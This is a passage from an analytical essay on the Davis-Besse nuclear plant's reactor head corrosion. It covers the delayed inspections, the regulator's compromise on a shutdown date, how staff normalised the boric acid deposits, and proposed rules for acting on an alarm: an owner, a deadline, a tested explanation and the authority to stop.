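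In 1999, the plant also promised a systematic search for the source of the rust during the next refuelling shutdown. The task force found evidence only of routine inspections. The plant had another chance to search at the start of the 2002 shutdown, while the system was still hot and under pressure, but managers had made that inspection optional and staff did not do it.

The last delay involved the regulator. After inspectors found dangerous nozzle cracks at another plant, the NRC asked operators in August 2001 to inspect the most susceptible reactors by the end of the year. FENOC wanted to wait until its spring refuelling shutdown. The NRC drafted an order to close the plant, then compromised on a shutdown date of 16 February 2002. GAO found that the agency had no specific guidance for such a decision. The agency's risk estimate was also too low, but still exceeded the level it generally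 accepted.

The leakage rules made waiting easier, because the plant could keep running with up to a gallon a minute leaking from an unknown source. Any leak that staff traced to the wall of the pressurised system, which includes the nozzles, required an immediate shutdown.

### Did the staff's idea of normal move?

Parts of the record support Dekker. As soon as a crew had cleaned the coolers, the system engineer began the paperwork for the next cleaning, and other teams planned maintenance around the cleanings. The task force describes the symptoms of leakage as part of the normal routine. Experience elsewhere also made the staff's confidence understandable. At the Turkey Point plant in Florida, more than 230 kg of boric acid had once collected on a reactor head and corroded it to a depth of only about 6 mm.

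The staff still noticed the deposits. On the videotape from April 2000, people inspecting the head are astonished and talk of "mountains" of boron. That month, an engineer began a checklist, noting signs of corrosion and leakage not seen in 1998 and recommending a detailed inspection, but nobody completed the form. A 1996 report had already warned that it was hard to tell whether the deposits came from a flange or a nozzle.

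Some staff knew what the colour meant. In 1998, boric acid dissolved steel nuts on a valve at the plant. A Davis-Besse engineer presented the lessons at an industry workshop in May 2001, including the failure to recognise red-brown deposits as a sign of major corrosion, and ended with a slide that read "May your boric acid always be white!" Red-brown deposits had by then been appearing on the reactor head for at least three years.

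All these documents were written before the discovery, but hindsight helped investigators pick them out, since a plant can file thousands of problem reports a year. The task force's verdict shows that the recorded facts were enough for someone who put them together, but not how likely anyone was to do so. People at Davis-Besse saw the trend but misjudged the danger. Dekker's claim fits their judgement of what was acceptable much better than it fits their ability to see change, which is all that a more sensitive chart would have improved.

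### What changed afterwards

The plant stayed closed for two years and restarted in March 2004. The NRC required more thorough examinations of reactor heads at all similar plants and trained its inspectors to recognise boric acid damage. The task force also recommended action levels for unidentified leakage, so that a rising trend would get closer attention before leakage reached the legal limit.

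In 2004, GAO judged that another case of severe head corrosion was unlikely soon, but that the NRC had completed less than half of its planned actions. It also criticised the NRC for having no plans to improve its detection of early decline, its guidance on shutdowns or its checks on whether past corrections had worked. The NRC disagreed with GAO's recommendations on early decline and shutdowns.

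In March 2010, six years after the restart, ultrasonic tests during a planned refuelling shutdown found that nozzles in the replacement head had also cracked. The tests examined the nozzles directly, so nobody had to interpret indirect signs such as a clogged filter or a patch of rust.

### From alarm to action

An alarm needs an owner who is responsible for finding the cause. In August 1999, an internal safety group at Davis-Besse reported that nobody had really taken ownership of the procedure for managing leakage. The boric acid programme had a named owner, but that person described the role as a caretaker's and was also responsible for several other systems. The neglected audit at Bhopal also suggests that warnings need an owner. British airlines already have to name such owners when they review flight data.

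The owner also needs a deadline, because without one each postponement can seem reasonable by itself. The 1996 report on the head deposits stayed open for nearly three years. When erosion is slow, the operator can work out how much margin a delay will use. If Gan's chart raises an alarm at the cooling plant on day 53, a 30-day investigation uses another 0.15 °C and leaves about 2.6 °C. That delay is acceptable, but another 500 days at the same rate would use nearly all the remaining margin.

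The owner has to test the explanation before the deadline. This means writing down what should happen if the explanation is right, and by when. If the cooling plant's operator blames a warm spell, the inlet temperature should return to 24.0 °C when the weather cools. If it does not, the alarm stays open and the operator may not substitute another untested explanation. Davis-Besse is the only evidence offered here for this rule, but it is unusually direct, because the valve repair, the air filters and the flange repairs each gave the staff a result they could have used to test their explanation.

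Finally, someone must have the authority to stop the drift while the cause is still unknown. At Davis-Besse, stopping meant shutting down a power station, and both the plant and the regulator wanted strong evidence first. One case cannot show how often such authority would prevent an accident or how many needless shutdowns it would cause. Stopping is much cheaper at the cooling plant. If the deadline passes without a tested explanation, the operator can suspend learning and cap the setpoint at its original value. If the controller caused the rise, this stops it but uses some extra electricity. If the temperature keeps rising, the operator knows to look for a fault in the plant or its sensors.
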